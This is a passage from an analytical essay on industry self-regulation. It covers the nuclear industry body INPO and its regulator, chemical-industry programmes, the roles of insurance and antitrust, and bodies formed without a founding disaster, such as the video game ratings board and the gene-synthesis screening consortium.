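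Changes in the wider economy can also confound these studies. The Society Pages describes a study in which Paul Stretesky and colleagues found that toxic releases fell as prosecutions and companies' self-policing increased. Both links disappeared when they accounted for national output and the number of industrial facilities. Maxwell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring emissions relative to output. But they measure what factories emitted whether or not an industry body had asked for cuts, so their study supports the view that firms respond to threats without showing whether they do so by building effective industry bodies.

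### Promises made under pressure

The simple theory of threats is that firms regulate themselves because they fear something worse. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which firms follow through after promising to regulate themselves. Their sample was American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

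Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But they were less likely to do so if they had made the promises under an explicit threat of penalties, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

The finding about explicit threats fits poorly with the simple theory, which predicts that the most frightened firms make the greatest effort. Short and Toffel's explanation is that managers who take on a commitment freely tend to feel bound by it, and an explicit threat can weaken that feeling.

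There is also a purely financial explanation. Suppose the $600 million body costs $50 million to launch and the other $550 million pays for years of inspections. If legislators drop their bill as soon as the industry announces the body, the firms get the full benefit for $50 million and have no reason to spend the rest. Regular government inspections change this calculation by revealing whether firms keep their promises. A firm may also be more willing to spend if it knows inspectors are watching its competitors.

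Neither explanation is certain. Regulators presumably threaten the firms they trust least, so the threatened plants may have been less willing to improve in ways that their records didn't show. And the study is about individual plants that feared penalties under an existing law, whereas INPO's founders feared new rules for a whole industry. Even so, the results suggest that a sudden threat may be enough to make firms promise to regulate themselves, but that they seem to need continued checking to keep the promise. Responsible Care had nobody to do that checking during its first decade in the United States.

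INPO's founders also acted under threat, so Short and Toffel's evidence might have led one to expect a largely symbolic body. INPO may have become more than that partly because the NRC continued to regulate the industry.

### The regulator behind INPO

The training of nuclear plant staff shows how this worked. In a 1982 Act on nuclear waste, Congress gave the NRC a year to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. INPO was already building an accreditation programme, in which its own experts would examine and approve each plant's courses. Its accrediting board first met in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant.

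According to the NRC's official history, *Training and Qualification*, the agency's staff proposed a binding rule in February 1984. The industry objected that utilities would then settle for meeting the rule instead of aiming higher, and INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that it would "end the march to excellence". But when the industry pressed for weak requirements on operators' experience, Commissioner Gilinsky wrote that it was "not yet capable of policing its members".

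In December 1984 the utilities promised to have ten training programmes ready for accreditation by the end of 1985 at every plant that had been fuelled by then. A month later Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a National Academy for Nuclear Safety, which would have trained the industry's staff. By September 1985 INPO had set up its own National Academy for Nuclear Training. The industry had begun accrediting courses before Moynihan acted, but his bill must have added to the pressure.

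In March 1985 the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation and agreed to put off new training rules for two years, provided that the industry kept its promise. This made p₀ − p₁ in the formula about as large as it can be, since a rule was very likely if the utilities failed and unlikely if they succeeded. Within five months of setting up its academy, INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, said that INPO would publicly name utilities that missed their deadlines, even though it kept its grades secret.

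The NRC checked INPO's results for itself. Its staff sat in on accreditation visits and board meetings, and audited training at eight utilities with accredited programmes. They concluded in 1987 that training was improving, and the following year the agency called the programme effective. But the NRC was judging a policy it had chosen, and a plant's safety depends on more than training. In March 1987, the month its two-year evaluation ended, the NRC shut Peach Bottom because operators had been sleeping on duty.

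Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that Congress had ordered the NRC to write binding rules. A federal appeals court agreed in April 1990, holding that the NRC had to make training standards mandatory rather than merely encourage utilities to meet them (Wald, 1990).

The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al* (1990), objected that the ruling intruded on a "highly effective, industry-developed program". It added that the NRC was looking for a way to comply with the ruling that would disturb the programme as little as possible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

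In 1991 the NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected their staff's draft rule as too prescriptive. The final rule, issued in 1993, required utilities to base their training on a systematic analysis of each job, as INPO's programme already did. The NRC treated accredited programmes as complying with the rule, so INPO did not have to change anything.

On the simple theory, the court's decision should have removed the reason for INPO's programme. A rule was now certain, so the utilities could no longer gain anything by trying to prevent one. Accreditation survived because it had become a convenient way to comply. The formula needs a small change to allow for this. Let L₀ be what the law costs an industry that has no body, and L₁ what it costs an industry that has one. The body pays if

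p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ > C

If the law is certain to pass but would cost firms $10 billion without a self-regulatory body and $9 billion with one, the body saves them $1 billion. That is more than the $600 million it costs. A government can therefore pass a law and still leave firms a reason to regulate themselves, as long as the law gives them credit for doing it well.

Congress was probably still reacting to Three Mile Island when it passed the 1982 Act, so this is not a clear case of a threat replacing a disaster. But the NRC set its two-year test six years after the accident and a year before Chernobyl. By then the utilities had a deadline and a regulator checking their progress, so their effort no longer depended only on executives' memory of 1979.

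A weakness of this arrangement, however, is that the regulator has its own reasons to believe the private body works, since it relies on that body and has defended it in court. A few years later, INPO and the NRC both missed the acid corroding the reactor at Davis-Besse.

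## Industry concentration, insurance and the power to punish

When the NRC put off its training rules in 1985, every utility stood to gain if the industry kept its promise, including any utility that left the work to others. Pressure on a whole industry doesn't prevent this free riding, so the firms have to prevent it themselves. That is easier when a few of them get most of the gain and can punish a firm that shirks.

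### A firm's share of the gain

Suppose a precaution costs one firm $15 million and saves its industry an expected $100 million, mainly by making it less likely that an accident ruins every firm's reputation. In an industry of five equal firms, the firm that pays gets back $20 million, so it takes the precaution out of self-interest. With 170 equal firms, roughly the membership of the American chemical programme, it gets back about $0.6 million and loses about $14.4 million, even though the precaution is worth just as much to the industry.

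If firms care only about money, a penalty has to cover the difference. With n equal firms, and amounts in millions of dollars, a firm takes the precaution when

100 ÷ n + (chance of detection × penalty) > 15

| Number of firms | Firm's share of the gain | Penalty needed if detection is 90% likely | Penalty needed if detection is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | None | None |
| 50 | $2 million | $14 million | $130 million |
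| 170 | $0.6 million | $16 million | $144 million |

Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, blamed free-riding of this kind for the "undersupply" of self-regulation.

The nuclear industry had a few dozen owners in 1979, so in number of firms it was much closer to the chemical industry than to an industry of five. Its utilities needed penalties too. But it had so few sites that INPO could afford to send a large team to each one regularly, which made bad practice likely to be discovered. An inspectorate with the same budget and ten times as many plants would have to visit each one far less often or inspect it much less closely.

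The table leaves out any loss a firm bears from its own accident beyond its equal share, such as a wrecked plant, so it understates how careful firms would be without penalties. It also assumes firms are the same size. A firm that bears more than 15 per cent of the industry's losses would take the precaution without the threat of a penalty, however many small firms there were. Lenox thinks large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept Responsible Care going for this kind of reason, even though others were free-riding on it. But Dow can't replace a worn valve at another company's plant, so the leading firms still need some way to make the others take precautions.

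Communities that police themselves often have rough ways to impose a large penalty. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and medieval trade fairs that threw out merchants who broke their word. A modern firm may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law forbids firms to organise a boycott. Firms can also resign, so a voluntary body can't impose a penalty larger than the value of membership. In the example with 170 firms, membership would have to be worth at least $16 million to each firm even if inspectors caught 90 per cent of offenders. Membership of Responsible Care was probably worth much less, since chemical firms outside the programme got the same protection for their share prices.

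### Large plants as a common cause

A reactor contains enough radioactive material to threaten a whole region. It also costs so much that few companies can own one. The same technology therefore makes spectacular accidents possible and keeps the number of operators small:

- large, expensive plants → spectacular accidents
- large, expensive plants → few operators → strong body

Road haulage is at the other extreme. Lorries kill a great many people, but a few at a time, and almost anyone can go into business with one. A researcher who compared the two industries would find a famous disaster and a strong industry body in nuclear power and neither in haulage, even if the disaster had contributed nothing to the creation or strength of that body. Plant scale confounds this comparison. To remove the confounder, the researcher would have to compare industries that had suffered a disaster with industries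 that had not, all with plants of similar size and cost.

The nuclear industry's structure was the same before and after the accident, so it can't explain when INPO appeared. Structure can still moderate the effect of an accident, and so explain why accidents led to a strong self-regulatory body in one industry and a weak one in another.

If industry structure is only a confounder, a concentrated industry should build a strong self-regulatory body even without a disaster. If structure is only a moderator, such an industry has the means to build one but still lacks a reason to. The nuclear utilities shared liability for accidents for four years without building such a body, which suggests that structure is a moderator, but four years in one industry is weak evidence.

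Offshore oil is a difficult case for both versions. Few companies drill in deep water because it is so expensive, and Deepwater Horizon was a spectacular accident, yet the industry still declined to build an independent inspectorate. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes oil, chemicals and forestry as industries dominated by a small number of very large firms. If she is right, the contrast between a few utilities and many chemical companies is too simple, and something besides the number of firms must partly explain the difference.

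### Nuclear power and chemicals compared

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the industry body | Every US operator; a few dozen owners in 1979 | About 180 firms at the start and 191 in 2000, with most firms outside |
| Competition for customers | Little until the late 1990s, because most utilities had local monopolies | Strong, at home and abroad |
| Visibility of conduct | Similar plants, which the same inspectors can compare | Very varied plants, with public emissions figures but no compulsory outside checks until 2005 |
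| Compulsory insurance | $1.06 billion of property cover at each site | No equivalent across the industry |
| Expulsion | No known case, but it would probably cost a plant its insurance | None by 2000, according to the association, and firms could leave cheaply |

A utility with captive customers could describe an embarrassing mistake to other utilities without losing any business to them. A chemical company would be describing its mistake to competitors, and might reveal trade secrets about its production methods. The utilities' plants also did the same job, so a chief executive whose plant ranked last could not easily argue that his business was different.

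Industry structure affects whether firms want to regulate themselves, as well as whether they can. Nash asks why drug makers have no code like Responsible Care, although a 1998 study estimated that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. She answers that patients experience the benefits of drugs directly. Chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public knows about the risks of chemicals but not the benefits, and blames the whole industry for one company's failure. On this account, an industry's shared reputation depends a good deal on what it sells and to whom, and less on the number of deaths than one might expect.

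During the 1990s the chemical association adopted methods closer to INPO's. In 1996 its board decided to give a committee the names of members that were falling behind. In June 2000 it voted to rank every member from 1 to 191 on some aspects of its performance and to send all of them the list, much as INPO's president reveals every plant's grade to the assembled chief executives. But Nash also reports that some chemical firms had apparently resigned when the association pressed them to improve. A utility had no comparable option if it wanted to keep running a reactor.

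This looks like the most important difference between the two industries, because it limits what any of the other pressures can achieve. Shame, for example, works on an executive who has to come back next year. But the comparison can't prove that this difference matters most, because the industries differ in five ways at once and we can't separate the effects.

### Expulsion and who joins

The threat of expulsion affects which firms join as well as how they behave afterwards. Suppose that membership is worth $3 million to any firm, and that following the rules costs a clean firm $1 million and a dirty one $8 million. If nobody checks, both firms join, and the dirty one gains the full $3 million by ignoring the rules. Economists call this adverse selection, because the arrangement attracts firms it would do better without. If the industry body inspects its members and reliably expels offenders,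 the dirty firm has no reason to join, while the clean one still gains $2 million.

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for adverse selection in four trade-association programmes in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection were the ones with a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

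The theory predicts this pattern, but Lenox offers the explanation only as speculation, and four programmes are too few to support a firmer conclusion. The industries also differed in other ways that could matter. For instance, the textile makers' code was optional, and Nash says the firms that adopted it tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Those firms might have joined to satisfy their customers, regardless of the penalties.

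Self-selection also means that having cleaner members does not prove a programme works. If the threat of expulsion keeps dirty firms out, they may carry on polluting outside it. Expulsion protects the programme's reputation, but it protects the public only if firms would rather improve than be left outside.

American chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, were in that position. Their association adopted a code in 1991. It suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three members that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and it later expelled nine more for refusing visits from auditors. The industry had far more than five firms. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 reviews and were less than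 halfway through their first three-year round.

The distributors could be this strict because their suppliers insisted on it. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a dissatisfied manufacturer could switch to another distributor. Eighteen manufacturers also paid for closer inspections of sites that stored particularly hazardous chemicals. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation". Clothing brands put similar pressure on factories in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza. In both cases, many small firms accepted real penalties because a much smaller number of big firms controlled their sales or supplies. It is unknown whether the distributors spilled less as a result, and Nash listed their code among those that researchers had yet to study.

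### Insurance as leverage

Nuclear utilities depend on one another because they insure one another through a mutual, NEIL. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site because it feared that an owner might be unable to pay for the cleanup after an accident. Only NEIL currently sells this cover. The credit-rating agency AM Best said in 2024 that NEIL insured essentially all American nuclear utility property (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

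If NEIL refused to insure a plant, the owner would violate a condition of operating it. Devanney writes on his blog that a plant outside INPO would find it "nearly impossible" to get insurance. No operator has tested this by leaving, but if he is right, an owner that left would lose nearly the full value of its plant, so INPO doesn't have the usual weakness of a voluntary body.

A mutual also gives its members a direct financial interest in one another's safety. If 50 equal owners insure one another and a clean-up costs $1 billion, each pays $20 million, so each has a good reason to want inspectors in every control room. But the careless owner also pays only $20 million, when without insurance it would have faced the whole bill. This weakens the incentive to take care, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

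Insurance therefore makes an industry safer only if what the insurer does to prevent accidents outweighs the carelessness that the cover encourages. Trout calls the difference the net regulatory effect. Insurers can inspect customers, charge risky ones more, make them bear part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. But critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win business and others whose requirements were only formalities. Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most when the danger is a rare catastrophe, and for frontier AI he would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. With a single insurer, customers cannot switch to a competitor after a bad inspection.

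Insurance premiums may be too small to change much by themselves. In the 1980s a reactor's private liability cover cost about $800,000 a year on average, and a poor safety record could add up to 30 per cent, or about $240,000, which would not persuade anyone to spend $15 million on a precaution. Refusing cover is a far heavier penalty, but so drastic that a utility might doubt its fellow owners would do it. Premiums probably matter more as a signal to a company's directors than as a cost.

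Insurance was an intermediate step between Three Mile Island and a strong INPO, so it doesn't compete with the accident as an explanation of INPO's strength. The NRC imposed its insurance requirement because of the accident, and Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* dates NEIL to 1980 and describes it as a response to the same event. But a regulator could in principle impose such a requirement without an accident having happened first.

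### When utilities lost their shelter

INPO developed when its members were local monopolies with regulated prices, which could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. If INPO depended on this protection from competition, it should have worked less well once nuclear plants had to compete. As states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

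Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed with regulated utilities. Her method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unsold plants from the change at the sold ones:

effect of sale = (sold plants after − sold plants before) − (unsold plants after − unsold plants before)

Suppose malfunctions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at plants that were sold and from 1.0 to 0.6 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale is then a fall of 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 counts as a national trend. This removes the effect of anything that changed malfunctions equally at all plants, such as a new federal rule.

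Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved at the plants that were sold. They had fewer unplanned changes in power caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. She points out that output was rising at the same time, which might have been expected to create more opportunities for things to go wrong. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points. Her explanation is that an owner in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stands idle, and so has good reason to prevent incidents that lead to long shutdowns, while a regulated utility that could recover its costs from customers had less to lose.

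The safety improvement may not be real. Serious incidents are rare, so Hausman's estimates were noisy, and a 2011 draft by Hausman claimed only that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased". In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the results for unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. This casts doubt on the claim that competition made plants safer, but it doesn't suggest that competition made them more dangerous.

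This is mildly encouraging for INPO. If a strong industry body needed members with captive customers, the plants that were sold should have fallen behind on safety, and there is no sign that they did. But the comparison can't show how much INPO contributed to safety, because both groups of plants were members throughout.

The test is less severe than it looks, however. Once built, reactors cost less to run than coal and gas plants, so their owners competed mainly with those plants. The new owners could still share safety lessons without helping a direct rival, because one reactor's success took few customers from another. Some of the buyers were large companies accumulating reactors, which left fewer owners to police. INPO was also about 20 years old by the time of most of the sales, and it may be easier to keep a strong body going among competitors than to get competitors to create one.

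Hausman qualifies the result, noting that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and that an owner expecting to close a plant soon may skimp on repairs. Her explanation also relies on a strict regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants, because the fear of a shutdown makes safety profitable.

INPO may face a harder test from companies developing small reactors. They are more numerous and more varied than the old utilities, and several are start-ups. According to E&amp;E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Oklo hopes to join INPO's programme for suppliers, while Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would say only that joining INPO's programmes was possible. If many of them stay out, INPO will have outsiders to deal with, as the chemical association always did.

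### The cost of concentration

The conditions that help firms enforce safety rules also help them run a cartel. A few companies that meet regularly, know one another's business and can punish a defector are well placed to fix prices or hold back output. Some agreements could serve either purpose. If every firm in an industry promises to delay a new product until it has passed a year of tests, the public may get a safer product, but the firms also get another year of sales from the old one. Critics raise the same objection to cooperation among AI developers.

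Safety rules can also drive out small competitors without any agreement on prices. Suppose that membership of a safety body costs every firm $15 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $3 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $30 million. The rule may still be justified, since a small company can cause a large accident. But the established firms usually write the rules, and they benefit when the start-up leaves the market, whether or not the rule prevents any accidents.

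In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pitofsky warned that self-regulation lets firms damage rivals "they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace", often out of public sight. He did not want competition law to block sincere efforts, and thought clear and fair procedures could prevent some of the abuse.

Lenox goes further and considers letting leading firms punish those that refuse to take part. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, so members could charge outsiders more for materials. That would make free-riding expensive, but the largest firms could use the same power against any competitor. Lenox accepts that a government would have to weigh the reduction in pollution against the risk of collusion.

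INPO has largely escaped this complaint, perhaps because utilities with local monopolies had no nearby rivals to exclude. Its closed meetings and confidential grades would be harder to defend in an industry where members could decide whether a new competitor got insurance.

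## Effective industry bodies that had no founding disaster

The rule for sorting cases has to come before the cases, because both sides can otherwise be selective. Anyone who believes that a founding disaster is necessary can usually find some scandal or panic in an industry's past, and a critic of that view can call any well-known body effective.

### A rule for sorting cases

A body had a founding disaster if its history meets five conditions:

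1. A particular accident happened on a known date. A scandal, a fall in prices or a long run of small losses does not qualify.
2. The accident killed many people or did great damage, or the authorities took emergency steps because they feared it would.
3. People blamed the industry.
4. The firms set up their body within five years.
5. The founders gave the accident as a reason at the time.

Five years is a generous limit, but a much shorter one would exclude the American version of Responsible Care, which chemical makers adopted more than three years after Bhopal. Three Mile Island meets the second condition because the governor advised some people to leave the area. The Mississauga derailment would count as a founding disaster for Canada's chemical industry only if the firms that signed the 1983 principles had cited it.

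Evidence of a body's effect needs a separate grade. The evidence is good if a comparison makes other explanations unlikely, and mixed if the comparisons conflict or leave serious doubts. It is poor if researchers looked and found no benefit, or if nobody has made a useful comparison.

Ideally, one researcher would classify each founding from documents of the time, and another would rate how effective each body was without seeing the classifications. Someone who already knows that a body succeeded may search harder for a disaster behind it, or for reasons to dismiss one. The rule can't remove this bias, because the outcomes of the cases below are already known, but it makes it easier to see when someone has applied the definition inconsistently.

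### Video games

In September 1993 a home version of Mortal Kombat, a fighting game with realistic gore, went on sale in the United States. Senator Joseph Lieberman called a hearing for December and planned a law to create a ratings body. Hours before the hearing began, the industry announced it would develop a common rating system. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* calls this an obvious ploy, but also the culmination of work that parts of the industry had started months earlier. Sega had introduced its own ratings that June.

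The video game industry's trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. According to ESRB's *Our History*, it began with five age categories and 17 standard descriptions of a game's content. The founders were responding to public anger and the prospect of a law. No accident had happened, so the ESRB had no founding disaster under the rule.

The best evidence of its effect comes from the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC, which sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy games rated M (for "Mature", meaning 17 and over). The share who succeeded fell steeply:

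| 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005–06 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

The first figure shows that in 2000, six years after the ESRB was founded, its ratings had done little to stop shops selling M-rated games to children.

The fall between 2005 and 2008 is also smaller than it looks. The 2005 survey included 100 local and regional shops, which sold to 63 per cent of the children, while national chains sold to 35 per cent. The shops that the FTC (2008) listed in its next survey all belonged to large chains, so it is fairer to compare only the chains, whose rate fell from 35 to 20 per cent.

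Shops might have become more careful about selling anything to teenagers, with or without the ESRB. But the same surveys covered music carrying a label that warns of explicit lyrics. In 2000 children had bought labelled music as easily as M-rated games, 85 per cent of the time. By 2012 the FTC found that 47 per cent could still buy the music, compared with 13 per cent for the games. Using the same subtraction as Hausman's study of reactor sales:

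(85 − 13) − (85 − 47) = 34 percentage points

The gap also appeared within single chains. In the 2010–11 survey, the FTC found that Target sold games to 8 per cent of the children and labelled music to 77 per cent. The figures were 16 and 59 per cent at Best Buy, and 10 and 29 per cent at Kmart. The number of attempts at each chain was small, and Kmart had done better on music than on games in 2008. Still, a general change in how shops treated teenagers can't easily explain why Target sold them labelled music so much more often than games.

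A difference between the two industries' programmes could explain it. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes the game industry as having the "strongest self-regulatory code" of the three entertainment industries it reviewed. The ESRB fined companies that advertised M-rated games to teenagers, while the music industry had declined to adopt any rules against marketing labelled music to children. According to the FTC, most of the big game retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers to check on them.

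Games also faced a stronger threat of legislation. In 2006 many state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban the sale of violent games to minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*. Fear of a ban may explain much of the improvement, though that fear could have worked through the ESRB by giving shops a reason to cooperate. In June 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that such bans violated the right to free speech, which removed most of the threat. A year later shops were refusing to sell to children as often as before. But by then nearly all the chains had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for identification, and the FTC was still checking, so this doesn't show that the industry would have kept it up without oversight.

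A defender of necessity could better object that the ESRB may have needed the Columbine school shootings to become effective. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*, a statement from a retailers' trade group, says the FTC began its surveys after the shootings drew attention to how easily children could get violent films and games. The shootings happened in 1999, five years after the industry founded the ESRB, so they were not its founding disaster, but they came before the improvement in sales.

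Columbine probably helped the game industry regulate itself, because it led the FTC to inspect the industry and publish embarrassing figures. But it doesn't explain the difference between games and music, because the FTC surveyed both. A government also doesn't need a disaster before it can send teenagers into shops to check what they are able to buy.

The ESRB succeeded mostly in shops. In 2009 the FTC found that six retailers' websites would all sell an M-rated game to someone paying with a gift card, and the ESRB had not rated most mobile games. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, also judged compliance unsatisfactory with a later label for games that contain loot boxes, which players pay for without knowing what they will get. Of 100 games with loot boxes that he downloaded from Google's app store, 71 lacked the label, according to *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for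 labels on games* (2023).

The surveys also do not show whether playing fewer violent games made children better off. But a body is effective if it improves its members' conduct, and the ESRB very probably made companies more careful about how they marketed M-rated games and who they sold them to. This example is enough to refute the claim that no industry can build an effective body without a founding disaster.

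### Securities dealers and the crash of 1929

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US securities industry's main self-regulatory body, oversees the firms that trade shares and bonds for the public. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in August 1939. FINRA's *Our History* traces that registration to the stock market crash of 1929, which led Congress to create the SEC in 1934 and pass the Maloney Act in 1938. The Act set up a system for associations of dealers to police their members under SEC supervision.

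The crash does not count as the NASD's founding disaster because it happened ten years earlier and was a fall in prices, not an accident. The dealers also gave other reasons for organising. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a history based on the association's early papers, describes an industry upset by unscrupulous newcomers, secret rebates and ruinous price-cutting.

The classification is less clear if the NASD's founding is dated to 1933, when the dealers began drafting a code under a New Deal law that let industries write rules with government approval. That was only four years after the crash, and the Depression caused the price-cutting. Without the crash, there might also have been no SEC for the NASD to register with. The NASD is therefore a borderline case and weak evidence for either side.

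Dealers wrote the NASD's rules, checked compliance and punished offenders, so it fits the definition of self-regulation. But it was *supervised self-regulation*, since the SEC largely drafted the Maloney Act and could step in if the association failed. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the act passed, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door in the hope of never using it. The NASD's record therefore can't show what dealers would have managed by themselves.

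Some evidence on that point comes from the same industry. Investment firms formed an association in 1912 with the stated aim of raising standards and protecting investors. It had no enforcement power, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The 1933 code, adopted under a New Deal law, gave their standards legal force. When the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935, the dealers kept a skeleton organisation going and worked with the SEC on a replacement. About 2,616 firms had joined the NASD by the end of 1939. Membership was still not universal in 1962, when about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered dealers belonged.

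The NASD was a strong body that could fine and expel its members, but there is little evidence that it was effective. Some early enforcement of the code targeted dealers who offered discounts, which protected other dealers from competition and did nothing for investors. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police dealers on Nasdaq, the share market it owned, after two economists noticed that the dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The NASD may still have done some good, but the episode makes it hard to assume that the penalties in its rulebook improved members' conduct.

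### Ships

The first ship classification society, now called Lloyd's Register, began in 1760 among customers of a London coffee house where merchants and marine insurers did business. According to a University of Oxford case study, a merchant choosing a ship or an insurer setting a premium had nowhere to look up how well the ship was built and might have to examine it himself. From 1764, according to the marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2024), the society published a register that graded ships after surveyors had examined their hulls and equipment. Lloyd's Register says subscriptions to the register paid for the surveyors.

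Ships often sank in the eighteenth century, but none of these accounts mentions a particular wreck as the reason for founding the society. The insurers needed information every working day, so they didn't need a catastrophe to persuade them to pay for it.

Lloyd's Register is still a poor counterexample to the necessity claim. It began more as inspection by customers than as self-regulation by shipowners, because insurers and merchants were grading other people's ships. There is also little sign that it made ships safer in its early decades. Boating NZ, a yachting magazine, reports that the first classifications were inconsistent because the society had no defined rules. A dispute then led to two rival registers between 1800 and 1833, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. In 1836 a parliamentary committee on shipwrecks concluded that the old system had encouraged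 bad construction, because it graded ships by their age and where they were built without looking closely enough at their strength.

Comparing wrecks among classed and unclassed ships wouldn't show whether classification made ships safer either, because owners of sound ships had more reason to seek a good grade.

### Synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to match sequences that customers send them, so somebody could order the genes of a deadly virus and assemble it. In November 2009 five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check both the customers and the sequences they ordered. The companies said they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity between them, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

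Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthesised DNA before the industry consortium was founded, but there had been a scare. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium, credits the episode with drawing considerable attention to screening. But it was a journalist's demonstration that harmed no one, and a short segment of DNA can't infect anybody, so the industry consortium had no founding disaster.

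This is the most relevant of the four cases for catastrophic hazards, because a virus made from synthesised DNA could in principle kill more people than a nuclear accident. It shows that competitors in such an industry can organise before a disaster.

It is much less clear whether the consortium is effective. It had 23 members by 2022. A new member has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC reports that the consortium does not require another test afterwards. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members have 80 per cent of the world market and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. That assumes no company outside the consortium screens orders, so the true share of unscreened orders may be lower.

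But the protection could also be much weaker than 80 per cent suggests. An attacker who picked a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, would face screening four times out of five, but one who looked for a supplier that didn't screen might avoid it altogether. A programme like this depends on the companies outside it more than INPO does, because every US nuclear operator is a member of INPO.

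The law did little to close the gap. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology, noted that companies had no legal duty to act on a suspicious order. Government guidance suggested that they refuse such orders and report them to the FBI, but companies could ignore it. Screening was still voluntary when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

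The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the consortium is effective, since few people may have attempted one. Test orders can provide better evidence. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. This suggests that screening at the time was easy to evade. To measure the consortium's effect, researchers would have to compare how often members and non-members refuse the same orders.

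### Counting every crisis

Someone who believes that effective self-regulation needs a shock could reply that each of these bodies had one. The ESRB had angry senators, the NASD had the crash, the gene-synthesis companies had the smallpox story, and London's insurers had shipwrecks every year.

That is true, but weak programmes have had crises too. The music industry's warning label came out of a mid-1980s campaign against explicit lyrics that also reached the Senate. The game industry went through much the same kind of scandal and ended up with fines and undercover shoppers, while the music industry had little more than the label. If a scandal counts as a disaster, both industries had one, so it can't explain why their programmes turned out so differently.

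A loose definition of "founding disaster" also changes the advice. Senators can hold hearings and reporters can place test orders at any time, so if those are enough to start an effective body, nobody has to wait for an accident.

### Easier and harder things to police

The ESRB formed without a founding disaster, but perhaps no effective body has ever done so in an industry where one accident could kill thousands. There are good reasons to treat these industries separately. The FTC could count thousands of ordinary transactions by sending teenagers to shops, whereas meltdowns are too rare to count. A shop that refuses to sell a game loses one sale, while shutting down a reactor for repairs can cost its owner a fortune, so a body in a dangerous industry needs much heavier penalties.

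However, there is very little evidence for the narrower claim. Only effective bodies can support it, and in the most dangerous industries the candidates are INPO and, if the accident study is right, Responsible Care. Two successes are far too few to rule out exceptions. The gene-synthesis consortium shows that a body can form in such an industry without a disaster, but it can't refute the narrower claim until someone shows that the consortium is effective.

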